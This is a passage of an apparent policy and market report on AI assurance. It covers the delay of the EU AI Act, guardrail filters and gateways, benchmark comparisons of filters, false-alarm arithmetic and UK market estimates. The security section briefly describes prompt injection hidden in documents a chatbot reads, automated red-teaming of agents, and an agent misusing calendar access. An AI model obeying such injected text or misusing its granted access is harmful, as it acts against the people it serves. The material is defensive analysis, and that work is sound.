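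Legislators justified the delay mainly by the lack of standards and guidance and the late appointment of national authorities. Without the delay, they argued, companies would spend a lot of money guessing what the law meant, and countries might apply it differently. This argument is strong because a vendor that built its bias tests in 2026 might have to rebuild them in 2027 once the relevant standard appeared, an expense that small vendors could least afford.

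One objection to postponing the law is that the standards were always voluntary, so their absence didn't prevent anyone from complying. A company can test hiring software for bias without a European standard, for example. Another objection is that postponement rewards lateness by giving more time to the institutions that failed to prepare.

The high-risk rules don't apply to a system that was on the market before the starting date unless its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that having a single unit on the market by then is enough to exempt later units of the same design. If the vendor sells one copy of its ranking software in November 2027, it can go on selling the same version for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, so a public hospital would eventually be covered. Every system launched during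 the 16 extra months may therefore escape the rules for as long as its design stays much the same. AI products change often, which limits the damage, but the rule also gives vendors a reason to argue that a new model is not a significant change.

I think some postponement was hard to avoid once the standards were this late, but legislators could have exempted fewer of the systems launched in the meantime.

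The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready. If the Commission lists a standard on data in July 2027, vendors will have five months to apply it.

### Notified bodies that have yet to be named

Member states have probably named very few notified bodies for AI, and perhaps none. No official count is available, but Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation procedures could start only after further EU and national legislation, possibly in early 2027. It called the extra year for products too short because countries had already left almost two years largely unused. Its members would have until August 2028 to obtain designation and then assess every AI device that needed assessment.

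The national authorities that designate these bodies should have been in place by August 2025. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some countries were behind in appointing the authorities. Germany's upper house passed the country's implementing law only in July 2026. In *KI-MIG* (2026), TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection companies, welcomed the law and asked for designation procedures to follow quickly.

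The Omnibus includes a stopgap for products. A body that already assesses medical devices, for example, may also assess the AI in them, provided its existing designation covered requirements such as independence and expertise. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The recitals describe this power to assess AI as lasting 18 months, which would end it six months before the duties for products begin. The article sets only a deadline for applying, so bodies that have applied can probably continue assessing AI after the 18 months.

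Biometric systems have no such stopgap, although their duties start eight months earlier. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications written by the Commission, for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. EN 18286 doesn't cover those requirements, so at present every new biometric system would need assessment by a notified body. If the standards and the notified bodies are both still missing in December 2027, a company with a new emotion-recognition product will have no lawful way to get it assessed. Systems for the police, immigration authorities and EU institutions avoid this problem because a public authority takes the place of the notified body. Some manufacturers face a milder version of this problem. For example, a toy maker can normally assess its own product if it follows toy standards, but if the toy contains high-risk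 AI, it must also have applied standards for all the AI requirements.

In some cases, the rules prevent companies from shopping for a lenient assessor, a weakness of other assurance markets. Normally the provider picks and pays its notified body, as New York employers pick their auditors. But where a company has built a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, or put one into a very large online platform, the Commission is responsible for any outside assessment the Act requires. It assigns the work to a notified body, and the company pays. This provision will cover few systems, because it applies only where the Act already requires an outside assessment, and national authorities remain responsible for AI in medical devices and similar products if it runs on the company's own model.

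### Selling compliance before the standards exist

A firm that sells "AI Act compliance" in 2026 can still do useful work. It can find a client's AI systems and work out which are high-risk, which is often a hard legal question. It can also draft the technical documentation, test the software, and build a quality system on EN 18286, which now has an official text. Most of this work would still be useful even if the standards changed the details.

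It cannot supply a presumption of compliance with Articles 9 to 15, because no listed standard yet gives one. It also cannot sell the hiring vendor an official certificate, because the Act provides for none where the vendor assesses itself. In September 2026 TÜV Austria's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) advertised TRUSTIFAI, a certification that companies could rely on "already today". Such a certificate may be based on careful testing, and a buyer may reasonably prefer it to the vendor's word, but it doesn't bind any authority. A firm that hopes to become a notified body has to be careful about what it sells now, because the Act bars notified bodies from consultancy that could compromise their judgement.

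There are no good figures on how the delay affected demand, so any estimate is a guess based on incentives. A vendor that budgeted for the August 2026 deadline now has good reason to hold most of that money until the standards appear. A vendor about to launch a product may launch it before December 2027 and buy no assurance. Some demand will survive, because large customers ask about compliance whatever the deadline, and a vendor that waits until autumn 2027 to start won't have time to do the work properly. The delay has probably postponed spending and eliminated some of it.

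Demand for outside assessment may depend more on a separate reform of the EU's medical-device law. In September 2026, TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned against using that reform to take medical devices out of the AI Act. In December, the association complained that the European Parliament's health committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety. Its members earn money from inspections and would lose business if medical devices were taken out. But medical devices are among the main products for which the Act relies on outside assessors, and legislators have already moved machinery to a separate regime.

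## Filters and gateways that control AI systems in use

A large trade, usually known as AI security, already sells filters for chatbots, and buyers don't have to wait for a European standard or any law to use them. In *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market*, Zeltser (2026) reports that a catalogue he helped build lists more than a hundred products that protect or monitor the data passing through running AI systems. Buyers can't judge how much risk these products remove unless someone has measured it.

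### Where each product sits

Suppose the hospital gives patients a chatbot that answers questions about their treatment. When a patient types a question, the hospital's application adds background, such as the patient's record and a drug leaflet, and sends everything to a language model. The model writes an answer, and the application shows it to the patient.

An input filter inspects the question and the background before they reach the model. Many input filters are classifiers, which score how likely a text is to be harmful and block it if the score is above a chosen threshold. Input filters look for dangerous requests, private data that should stay inside the hospital, and "prompt injection", which is text that tries to override the model's instructions. Somebody could hide such text in the leaflet, so the filter has to read the leaflet as well as the patient's question.

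An output filter checks the model's answer before it reaches the user. It might remove another patient's phone number or block a harmful instruction that nothing in the question suggested. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a testing laboratory's plan for comparing these products, treats the input and output filters as two parts of one "AI firewall" between the application and the model.

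A gateway is a single point through which an organisation sends its AI traffic. It can choose which model gets each request, keep a log and limit spending. According to Agent Security Index, an online directory of these tools, Fortinet's gateway sets a budget for each team and includes filters that block attacks and data leaks. Zeltser advises buyers to ask what happens to their application when the vendor's service goes down. The hospital would then have to choose between a chatbot that stops and one that carries on unfiltered. He also suggests asking which data leave the buyer's systems, because a filter on the vendor's computers may receive the same patient records it is supposed to protect.

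Usage controls cover AI that the hospital never bought. A doctor might paste a patient's letter into a public chatbot to shorten it. Software in the browser or on the network can recognise the site and warn the doctor, remove the patient's name or block the request, but it doesn't work if the doctor uses their own phone.

Permission limits restrict which tools an AI agent can use. If the hospital lets an agent move appointments, it can give the agent an account that opens the calendar but not the pharmacy system. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to other software, and an MCP gateway controls which of these tools each agent may use. I think these limits are more dependable than filters, because a filter has to estimate whether a text is harmful, whereas an agent with no access to the pharmacy system can't order drugs,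 whatever anyone tells it.

Permissions don't help when an agent misuses access it needs, for example by cancelling every appointment on Monday. *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a "kill switch" that administrators can use to shut down an agent, cut off its network access and stop it from restarting. Somebody still has to notice the problem and restore the appointments. Fewer than a dozen products in Zeltser's catalogue help with incident response or recovery.

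Automated testing takes place before release. Dreadnode's software attacks an agent with more than 100 simulated tactics and ranks the weaknesses it finds by severity. Fiddler's platform tries different models and settings to find the combination with the least risk. Of these products, pre-release testing tools come closest to assurance because they produce findings about a system. But Fiddler also sells filters for use after release, and a company that sells both tests and filters has a commercial interest in finding faults that its filters can fix.

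Many products do several of these jobs. Zeltser reports that about a third of the coverage claims in the catalogue concern something other than the product's main purpose.

### From start-ups to security suites

Several of the best-known start-ups are older than ChatGPT. Lakera was founded in 2021, and Protect AI and HiddenLayer in 2022. Large security firms soon began buying start-ups like these. Cisco agreed to buy Robust Intelligence in August 2024, Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Protect AI in April 2025, and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera in September 2025. Also in 2025, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security and F5 bought CalypsoAI.

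The buying continued in 2026. Palmer's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) described bringing AI tools in-house as a theme of much of the year. In August, Anaconda, which sells software for data scientists, bought Enkrypt AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026), and Fortinet bought Virtue AI for its automated testing and runtime protection (SecurityInfoWatch, *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security*, 2026). On 3 November, CrowdStrike announced that it would buy Fiddler and Dreadnode. The Wall Street Journal put the combined price at $495 million, apparently about four-fifths of it for Fiddler.

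Some specialists are still raising their own money. HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). But few independent sellers of filters remain. In November 2026, Agent Security Index marked 28 of its 102 tools as acquired or owned by a parent company. Ownership is much more concentrated in its filter category, where eight of the 17 products come from large technology companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, and six more are marked as acquired or owned by a parent company. One of the remaining three is an open-source library whose developers last updated the code in January 2024. Gartner (2026) expects large security companies to keep buying start-ups.

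A buyer can benefit a lot when a suite absorbs a product. The hospital deals with one supplier, which is less likely than a start-up to run out of money. The filter may also work better if it can use information from the rest of the suite. For example, a strange request is more suspicious if the same user's laptop has just shown signs of a break-in. CrowdStrike plans to feed Dreadnode's findings into the product that maps a customer's agents, so that the product can recommend fixes.

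Customers' losses tend to come later, when the new owner may stop supporting competitors' systems or drop products that don't fit. In July 2026, about a year after Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI, the maintainers of LLM Guard, Protect AI's free toolkit of filters, archived it with a notice that development had ended. The purchase may not have been the reason, and anyone can still copy the code, but users now have to keep up with new attacks by themselves. Zeltser advises customers to settle in advance what happens if the vendor is sold, including how they would get their data out.

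Old test results also become harder to use. Check Point now sells Lakera Guard as Check Point AI Guardrails, and a buyer who finds a test of Lakera Guard can't easily tell whether the results still apply to the product.

A different problem arises if an AI developer buys a company that tests its models. The testers might get much better access to the models, but their third-party tests would become first-party ones. Customers would have to wonder whether the testers looked as hard for faults in their owner's models as in competitors'. Anthropic's purchase of Opaque Systems, reported in October (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*), doesn't raise this concern because Opaque's technology protects data and doesn't judge models. Google is a closer case, since it sells both its own models and Model Armor, a filter that works with any company's model. A hospital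 that uses both could reasonably get its tests from another company.

### What independent tests found

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is the broadest independent comparison. The researchers do not work for filter vendors, and their project had a grant from the UK AI Security Institute. They tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including both specialised filters and general language models asked to judge whether a text was harmful.

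The test set had 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless plain requests, and 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless answers. The tests also included four sets of requests disguised by role-play or some other trick, and two public sets of prompt injections.

| Task | System | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | Qwen3Guard (open, specialised) | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Plain requests | gpt-oss-120b (open, general) | 93.5% | 0.3% |
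| Answers | Qwen3Guard | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Answers | GPT-5.2 (commercial, general) | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Disguised requests | Lakera Guard (commercial, specialised) | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Disguised requests | GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard (open, specialised) | 92.1% | 0.3% |

Free specialised filters judged plain requests and answers as well as the best general models did, and much faster. Qwen3Guard took 0.19 seconds to judge a request, compared with 0.72 for gpt-oss-120b. The general models did better on disguised requests because they flagged far fewer harmless texts.

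Lakera Guard would flag a much smaller share of the hospital's ordinary traffic than its 81.9% suggests. The researchers labelled a harmless request as harmless even when it was framed like an attack, such as a request for a cake recipe inside a suspicious role-play, and few patients write like that. Check Point could argue that a security product should flag the suspicious framing itself. That argument is fair for a filter that guards an agent, but weaker for one that only looks for harmful content.

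The zeros in the table may understate the true error rates, because 300 harmless examples are too few to rule out a rate close to 1%. Most testers in Singapore's pilot had the same problem, since they used only a few hundred cases. The researchers also left out borderline requests, which filters are most likely to get wrong.

The way researchers build a test can change its results. In the first run, a small model from the French company Mistral caught about 97% of the harmful requests, clearly the best score. The researchers had used another Mistral model to write some of the examples, and suspected that the similar style made these easier for the small model to detect. When they had a different model reword those examples, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

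Results also go out of date quickly. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025), an earlier study in the same series, found that general models asked whether a question was "harmful or not" largely outperformed the specialised filters on the market. A year later, general models still mostly did better on disguised requests, but no longer on plain ones.

Evidence on agents is thinner because *BELLS-O* did not test them. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* tested open filters on agents' work and found some promise against prompt injection but serious gaps in detecting faulty tool use. Any filter will protect less well against determined attackers than it does in a fixed test.

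### Tests that vendors wrote

Many of the comparisons available to buyers come from companies that sell filters. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, a paper by the vendor of DKnownAI Guard, ranked that product ahead of products from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera. It caught 96.5% of the threats but wrongly flagged 9.6% of the harmless texts. Waibl and colleagues point out that the AI Guardrails Index, which compares 24 systems, comes from Guardrails AI, a vendor whose own products lead most of the index's categories.

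Even honest vendors may write tests that suit their products, since they build both around the same idea of what an attack looks like. They may also tune the product before testing it. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark paper that calls Lakera a competitor, notes that one of Lakera's published figures comes from an internal test with the filter adjusted to each customer. *BELLS-O* used Lakera's default settings, so a buyer who pays for tuning may get better results than *BELLS-O* suggests, but has no outside evidence of how much better.

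Sellers sometimes publish results that show weaknesses in the products. Palo Alto Networks, which sells filters, found in its own comparison that output filters raised few false alarms but sometimes missed harmful answers. It attributed the low number of false alarms largely to the models, which had learned to refuse harmful requests and so produced little for the filters to flag.

A vendor can also advertise its results on a test that somebody else wrote, which are better evidence than results on its own test. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* announced that IBM's filters held six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a third-party benchmark built from 40 datasets. But GuardBench is older than most current filters and doesn't report how long filters take to run or what they cost.

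### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose the hospital's chatbot gets a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones. The filter then flags 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its 10,940 alarms are correct.

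Vendors' tests can hide this because they contain a far larger share of attacks than ordinary traffic does. NeuralTrust tested its filter on 10,800 attacks and 10,800 harmless texts. At one setting, the filter caught 91.2% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the harmless texts. Because half the texts were attacks, 97.8% of its alarms were right. At the same rates, the hospital would get 912 correct alarms and about 21,000 false ones, so only 4% of its alarms would be right.

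The share of requests that are harmful matters as much as the quality of the filter. If a tenth of the million requests were harmful, as might happen with a public chatbot that people were trying to break, the hospital's filter would raise 104,000 alarms, and 91% of them would be correct.

The percentage of harmless texts that filters flag therefore deserves more attention than it usually gets. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, measured it at 0.1% for Meta's Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. In the hospital's traffic, these rates would mean about 1,000, 6,000 and 22,000 false alarms.

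A buyer can change the filter's threshold. When NeuralTrust lowered its own from 0.95 to 0.85, the filter caught 92.0% of attacks. In the hospital's traffic, that would stop eight more harmful requests but add at least a thousand false alarms. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. If that cut detection to 80% and false flags to 0.1%, the hospital would get 1,799 alarms, 44% of them correct, but would miss 200 harmful requests instead of 50. The better choice depends on how much harm a missed request would do, since the hospital might accept 150 more rude answers but not 150 more that give lethal doses.

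Layering filters can do more. Suppose a second filter with the same accuracy checks only the 10,940 requests that the first one flagged. If the two make unrelated mistakes, about 1,000 alarms remain and 90% of them are right, although the hospital now misses 98 harmful requests. If the second filter instead repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,900 alarms remain and only 15% are right. Filters that tend to make the same mistakes are therefore a poor combination. A fast specialised filter followed by a slower general model might work better. Waibl and colleagues think that many specialised filters react to the surface features of a text, while general models judge it from a broader understanding. Only about one request in a hundred would have to wait for the second check.

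The hospital could instead block a request if either filter flags it. If the filters' mistakes were unrelated, the hospital would miss only two or three harmful requests in the million but would block nearly 20,000 harmless ones.

Human reviewers can correct false alarms, if the hospital can afford them. At one minute each, 10,940 alarms take 182 hours, or about 23 working days. The work is dull, and a reviewer who finds that nine alarms in ten are false may start to dismiss them without reading. Review suits decisions that can be delayed, such as whether to suspend an account, but patients won't wait a day for an answer. Reviewers also can't find the 50 harmful requests that raised no alarm unless they read some of the traffic that the filter passed.

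False alarms are a bigger problem with agents, because one task can involve many steps. If a filter has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping each step, it will interrupt about 39% of harmless 50-step tasks, and staff will soon want to switch it off.

### No agreed way to state performance

There seems to be no agreed standard for reporting how well a filter works. Two commercial laboratories began work on the problem in 2026, each with its own method.

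SecureIQLab's plan has 32 scenarios, of which eight test for false alarms. One tests whether a product blocks security training material because it mentions attacks, and another whether it mistakes an order number for a password. The laboratory considered 18 products for the test, which excludes stand-alone firewalls for agents. It uses the vendors' recommended default settings, as many customers do. A product gets 100% for an attack that it blocks and logs, 75% if it only blocks it and 25% if it only logs it. A single score can therefore hide differences in how products respond to attacks. If all attacks counted equally, a product that blocked and logged 60% of them would score the same as one that blocked 80% without logging any.

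The plan follows rules from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, which require a laboratory to announce its tests, disclose who paid for them and treat all products equally. The rules make a test fairer, but they don't specify which attacks it should include or how many false alarms are acceptable. SecureIQLab says it pays for the work itself, but vendors must buy the right to use the results in their marketing, so the most likely buyers are vendors whose products did well. It planned to publish in July 2026, but no comparative results appear to be public.

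The other laboratory, NSS Labs (2026), announced in March that nobody had yet independently tested these products. That overlooked the previous year's academic work, but it was fair as a comment on commercial testing. NSS Labs calls the products "AI protection systems" and divides the test differently, with separate parts for agents' use of tools and for performance under stress. Vendors don't see all the test cases in advance (NSS Labs), which makes it harder to prepare a product for the test alone. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that F5, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft, all of which sell filters, supported the laboratory's white paper on the subject. Because the methods differ, a buyer couldn't compare the two laboratories' scores.

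A simple common reporting format could give the shares of harmful texts caught and of harmless texts flagged at a stated threshold, the number and source of the texts of each kind, and the expected number of alarms per million requests. The better tests already include most of these figures.

Zeltser advises buyers to try a few products in their own environment. The hospital could run a filter for a month without letting it block anything, then read a sample of the alarms to estimate how many were false. Estimating how many harmful requests the filter misses is much harder. In the earlier example, the filter passes about 989,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful, so someone who read 1,000 of them would have only a 5% chance of finding a harmful one. The hospital would have to plant harmful requests of its own and count how many got through.

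## How large the market is, and the UK's plan to improve it

The most detailed public estimate of the AI assurance market's size covers only Britain. In November 2024 the UK government reported that 524 firms supplied AI assurance there, employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA). GVA is the value of what a firm produces minus what it pays other firms for materials and services. It is roughly wages plus profits, so it is smaller than sales.

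### What the £1.01 billion includes

The 524 firms comprise 84 specialists, 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms that also do other work, and 33 "in-house adopters", which use AI and have their own assurance staff. The estimate leaves out universities and non-profit groups because they don't sell services commercially.

The specialists contribute £0.36 billion, a little over a third of the total. The government's report doesn't divide up the rest, but it gives the specialists' and developers' combined share of the workforce as 96%. That leaves about 500 people for the 215 diversified firms and adopters, or two or three each. If workers in every group produce about the same value, the developers, which are companies that build AI, account for roughly £0.61 billion, or three-fifths of the market, and the diversified firms and adopters for about £0.04 billion.

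Some developers sell testing tools to other companies, but the report doesn't separate these sales from developers' work on their own systems. Suppose the vendor of the hospital's ranking software employs ten people to test it. At the average of about £80,000 per worker, they would add £800,000 to the measured market if the estimate counts their work. If the vendor then replaced five of them with an outside auditor who cost the same, the hospital would have much better evidence, but the measured market would barely change.

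Developers' own tests are worth doing because they can catch faults before anyone is harmed. But the specialists' £0.36 billion is a better guide to the size of independent assurance. Even that figure is probably too high, because specialists also sell advice, training and software. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market.

The number of specialists had apparently risen from 17 to 84 in two years. The earlier count seems to come from the UK government's *Artificial intelligence sector study*, which covered the whole AI industry. Different researchers did the two studies, so some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search for assurance firms. The specialists are mostly very small or medium-sized, but their average GVA of £4.3 million would support about 50 workers each, so a few larger firms probably produce much of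 the £0.36 billion.

The roadmap's foreword mentions 524 companies, but its introduction mentions 161 "UK-based" firms, and officials didn't explain the difference. The larger number most likely includes foreign companies that sell assurance in Britain. If all 84 specialists are among the 161, only 77 of the other 440 firms are UK-based. The government also says Britain's market is larger, relative to its economy, than those of the United States, Germany and France. That ranking may depend partly on how the researchers assigned multinational companies to countries.

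Comparing assurance with the whole AI industry also suggests that the definition of assurance is generous. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put AI-related employment at 86,139 and GVA at £11.8 billion. The assurance workforce equals about 15% of those jobs, and its GVA about 9% of the industry's. These percentages are rough because the studies use different definitions, but 15% is a large share for a field that officials call "nascent".

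### Two forecasts for 2035

The government forecast in 2024 that the market's GVA would be £6.53 billion in 2035, and in 2025 it published a forecast of £18.8 billion for the same year. The market's GVA was £1.01 billion in 2024, so it would have to grow by about 18.5% a year to reach the lower figure and about 30% a year to reach the higher one.

Frontier Economics, the consultancy that produced the original estimate, explains the lower forecast in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*. The market reaches £6.53 billion if it keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the current barriers remain, so the forecast requires no new policy. But in the foreword to the 2024 report, the minister says the market could move beyond £6.53 billion "if action is taken", which makes that figure sound as if it depends on government action.

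Such a projection is also unreliable, because five years of growth from a very small base is weak evidence of how the market will grow over the next eleven, particularly when the products keep changing. If growth averaged 12% instead of 18.5%, the market would reach only about £3.5 billion.

The £18.8 billion forecast assumes that Britain overcomes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. The reasoning is reasonable, since companies that use more AI will have more AI to check. But the roadmap gives no model, and doesn't state how much adoption the forecast requires or how much each user would spend on assurance. It lists an economic analysis among its sources, so the figure may be an optimistic scenario from that work. Officials were also inconsistent about whether £18.8 billion was a minimum or a maximum. The roadmap's foreword puts the market at "over" that amount, but Clark (2025), the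 minister who signed the foreword, put it at "as much as" that amount in a statement to Parliament the same day.

In 2024 the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, promoted a paper with an even more ambitious forecast, which valued the global AI assurance market at $276 billion by 2030. The paper estimated that Britain could earn over £18 billion a year from it by then, nearly the government's higher figure but five years sooner.

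### Gartner's smaller numbers

Gartner's forecasts are far lower. In February 2026, it expected spending on "AI governance" to reach $492 million that year and to pass $1 billion by 2030. In August, it forecast $275 million of spending on AI governance platforms in 2026, 44% less than its February figure.

The February figure may include more than platforms, such as advice on how to use them, although Gartner published it under a headline about the market for platforms. Or Gartner may have revised its estimate. The August release doesn't mention the earlier figure, so it's unclear which explanation is right. The forecasts also imply different growth rates. In the February forecast, spending would have to grow by only about 19% a year to reach $1 billion by 2030, whereas in the August forecast, platform spending rises by 68% in 2027 alone.

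The August forecast for all products for "securing AI" is $2.8 billion in 2026. Besides governance platforms, this includes $508 million for application security, $433 million for controls on how staff use AI, and $251 million for gateways. Another $1.4 billion, nearly half the total, is listed as "other", which Gartner doesn't define in its release.

Even the full $2.8 billion is only about 11 cents for every $100 of the $2.59 trillion that Gartner (2026) expects the world to spend on AI in the same year. More than half of AI spending goes on infrastructure such as servers and chips, but excluding infrastructure raises the share to only about 24 cents per $100. The same forecast has a separate line of $51 billion for "AI cybersecurity", which Gartner doesn't define either. This is 18 times the total for securing AI, so it presumably consists mainly of security products that use AI, not products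 that protect it.

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, Britain, 2024 | £1.01 billion GVA | 524 firms, including AI developers and companies that use AI |
| UK government, Britain, 2024 | £0.36 billion GVA | The 84 specialists among them |
| Gartner, world, 2026 | $492 million of spending | "AI governance" |
| Gartner, world, 2026 | $275 million of spending | Governance platforms |
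| Gartner, world, 2026 | $2.8 billion of spending | All products for securing AI |
| Social Market Foundation, world, 2030 | $276 billion | AI assurance, broadly the safety, security and reliability of AI products |

These estimates can't all describe the same market. Gartner's growth rate implies that worldwide spending on products for securing AI was about $1.5 billion in 2025. The British estimate for the previous year is about $1.3 billion, and Britain doesn't account for most of the world's spending. The figures probably differ mainly because the British one includes the work of consultants and developers' own staff, while Gartner counts software and platforms. Spending would have to more than triple every year to get from Gartner's $2.8 billion to the think tank's $276 billion in four years.

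People who quote a market size for AI assurance can therefore choose from widely different figures. An auditor in New York or a company that certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 would fit the British definition but not Gartner's, which covers mostly risk-control products. None of the estimates isolates how much companies spend on having outsiders examine their AI, which a buyer like the hospital might most want to know. The lack of an agreed boundary is only weak evidence that the market is immature, because analysts also disagree about the size of much older industries.

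### What business leaders knew

The 2024 study estimated that possible demand exceeds the market's current turnover by between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion. The upper figure is nearly five times the lower one, so neither is a reliable basis for a business plan. The study also included a survey that helps explain why demand might be low.

DG Cities, a consultancy, surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries online about which assurance methods they knew. Nearly all knew of risk assessments (98%), performance testing (94%) and compliance audits (94%). Fewer knew of bias audits (62%) and conformity assessments (61%), the family of checks that includes testing and certification. Only 37% knew of model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works, and 35% knew of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

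Companies were using the best-known methods long before AI. A factory manager knows about risk assessments from fire safety, but may not know how to do one for a chatbot. Knowing of a method also doesn't mean using it, let alone using it well. Although 94% had heard of compliance audits, only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI complied with existing British rules.

Interviews with 30 senior leaders support this reading. People who worked on self-driving vehicles were used to safety testing and easily recognised the idea of assurance, while those in finance preferred to talk about risk management. A company may therefore buy assurance under another name, which makes the market harder to measure and to sell to.

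Researchers also held focus groups with 35 members of the public. Participants didn't always want to know how assurance worked, and looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, a recommendation or a quality mark. This makes a trustworthy mark valuable, but an undeserved one could mislead many people who would never read the report behind it.

Frontier Economics identified four reasons for the market to fall short of its potential, and the hospital illustrates them well.

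- Information asymmetry: the hospital can't tell a careful auditor from a careless one, so it has little reason to pay more for the careful one.
- Positive externalities: an audit of the ranking software also benefits job applicants and other hospitals. They don't pay for it, so the hospital may buy less auditing than would be best for everyone.
- Uncertainty about the AI market: the hospital may put off an audit if it doesn't know which AI it will be using next year.
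- Coordination failure: auditors, vendors and buyers would all gain from a common method, but none of them wants to adopt one alone.

### The roadmap's four barriers

The UK government's September 2025 roadmap for improving the market focuses on outside assessors and lists four barriers: quality, skills, access to information, and innovation.

Officials wrote that buyers can't easily judge the quality of the services. People can already get certificates in AI assurance, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issues them. The roadmap also cites the World Privacy Forum's 38% figure for faulty governance tools, but doesn't mention how small the sample was.

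The government worked with the Alan Turing Institute to find out what skills AI auditors need. Auditors need to understand a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Those who audit governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while those who test models need deeper technical knowledge. Assurance firms mostly train their own auditors, because courses are expensive and often of little practical use. A small firm therefore pays to train people whom a larger competitor can then hire.

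Vendors worry that giving auditors access to information will expose their trade secrets. They may also hand over more than the auditor needs or lack the records altogether. A secure enclave may help protect trade secrets, though it can't supply records the vendor never kept. It is a protected computing environment in which an outsider can test a model without taking a copy of the model or its data. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, has tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology.

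The last barrier is innovation. New kinds of AI need new tests, but assurance firms often can't see how developers build their systems, and investors have little incentive to pay for research into such tests. The government had already run a small grant competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which gave four teams a total of just over £500,000 to develop ways of auditing bias in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education.

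### People, processes or firms

Officials considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance. Suppose the hospital is choosing someone to check its ranking software for bias. With professional certification, it could ask whether the individual auditor had passed an exam or belonged to a register. With process certification, it could ask whether the auditor's procedure for testing bias had a quality mark. With accreditation, it could ask whether UKAS had examined the auditor's firm. The hospital would probably prefer certification of the ranking software itself, but the roadmap excludes that.

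The government judged the market too immature for process certification. Standards for testing performance and bias exist, but most are new and few firms have adopted them. Auditors often combine several methods to suit a client, so certifying each one would be complicated. A quality mark could also make people think experts agree on a method when they don't, and it could discourage a firm from improving a procedure it had just paid to certify. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval took six months to a year on average, according to a 2021 survey. Many firms stayed out because of the expense.

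These objections are convincing for chatbots and agents, but less so for simple tests. New York's rules already define the impact ratio, yet more than half of the published audits contained a ratio that the city's formula can't produce. Somebody could write a certifiable procedure for that calculation now, and it would catch mistakes that auditors evidently missed when relying on professional judgement.

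Officials also thought accreditation of assurance firms was premature. Firms offer such different services that a single set of requirements would be hard to write, and accreditors had few suitable standards to assess them against. UKAS has since finished its ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation pilot, but it covers firms that certify management systems, not firms that test models.

The government therefore chose to start with people. It pointed to the UK Cyber Security Council, which set common standards of competence for a profession that had lacked them. But officials thought it might be premature to create a regulated professional body for AI assurance, so the plan begins with "building blocks", including a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills each role requires.

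This order is sensible, because a list of skills can be useful before every technical standard exists. But an examiner can't test whether candidates know the right way to audit a chatbot until experts have some idea of what that is. A qualified auditor may still lack the data to do the job, or depend on the client for next year's income. Mittelstadt's evidence on earlier codes of ethics was also discouraging for the voluntary code, and members can leave a voluntary scheme.

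The plan also does little to make anyone buy assurance. Frontier Economics had suggested five areas for policy, including accreditation schemes for assurance products and professionals, and incentives to use assurance. The roadmap took up research funding, a consortium and, more tentatively, professional certification, but its immediate actions include no direct incentive for buyers. In the 2024 report, officials hoped to build a self-assessment tool called AI Management Essentials into government purchasing. That could give suppliers a commercial reason to improve their processes, although they would be assessing themselves. Britain's plan risks producing well-trained auditors with too few clients, whereas New York created demand without ensuring quality.

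### The consortium and the innovation fund

The government launched the consortium on 9 June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) names BCS, the professional body for computing, as its partner. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), BCS chairs the consortium and leads its work on professional standards. The National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute lead the work on measurement, while techUK, a trade association for technology companies, leads an industry advisory group.

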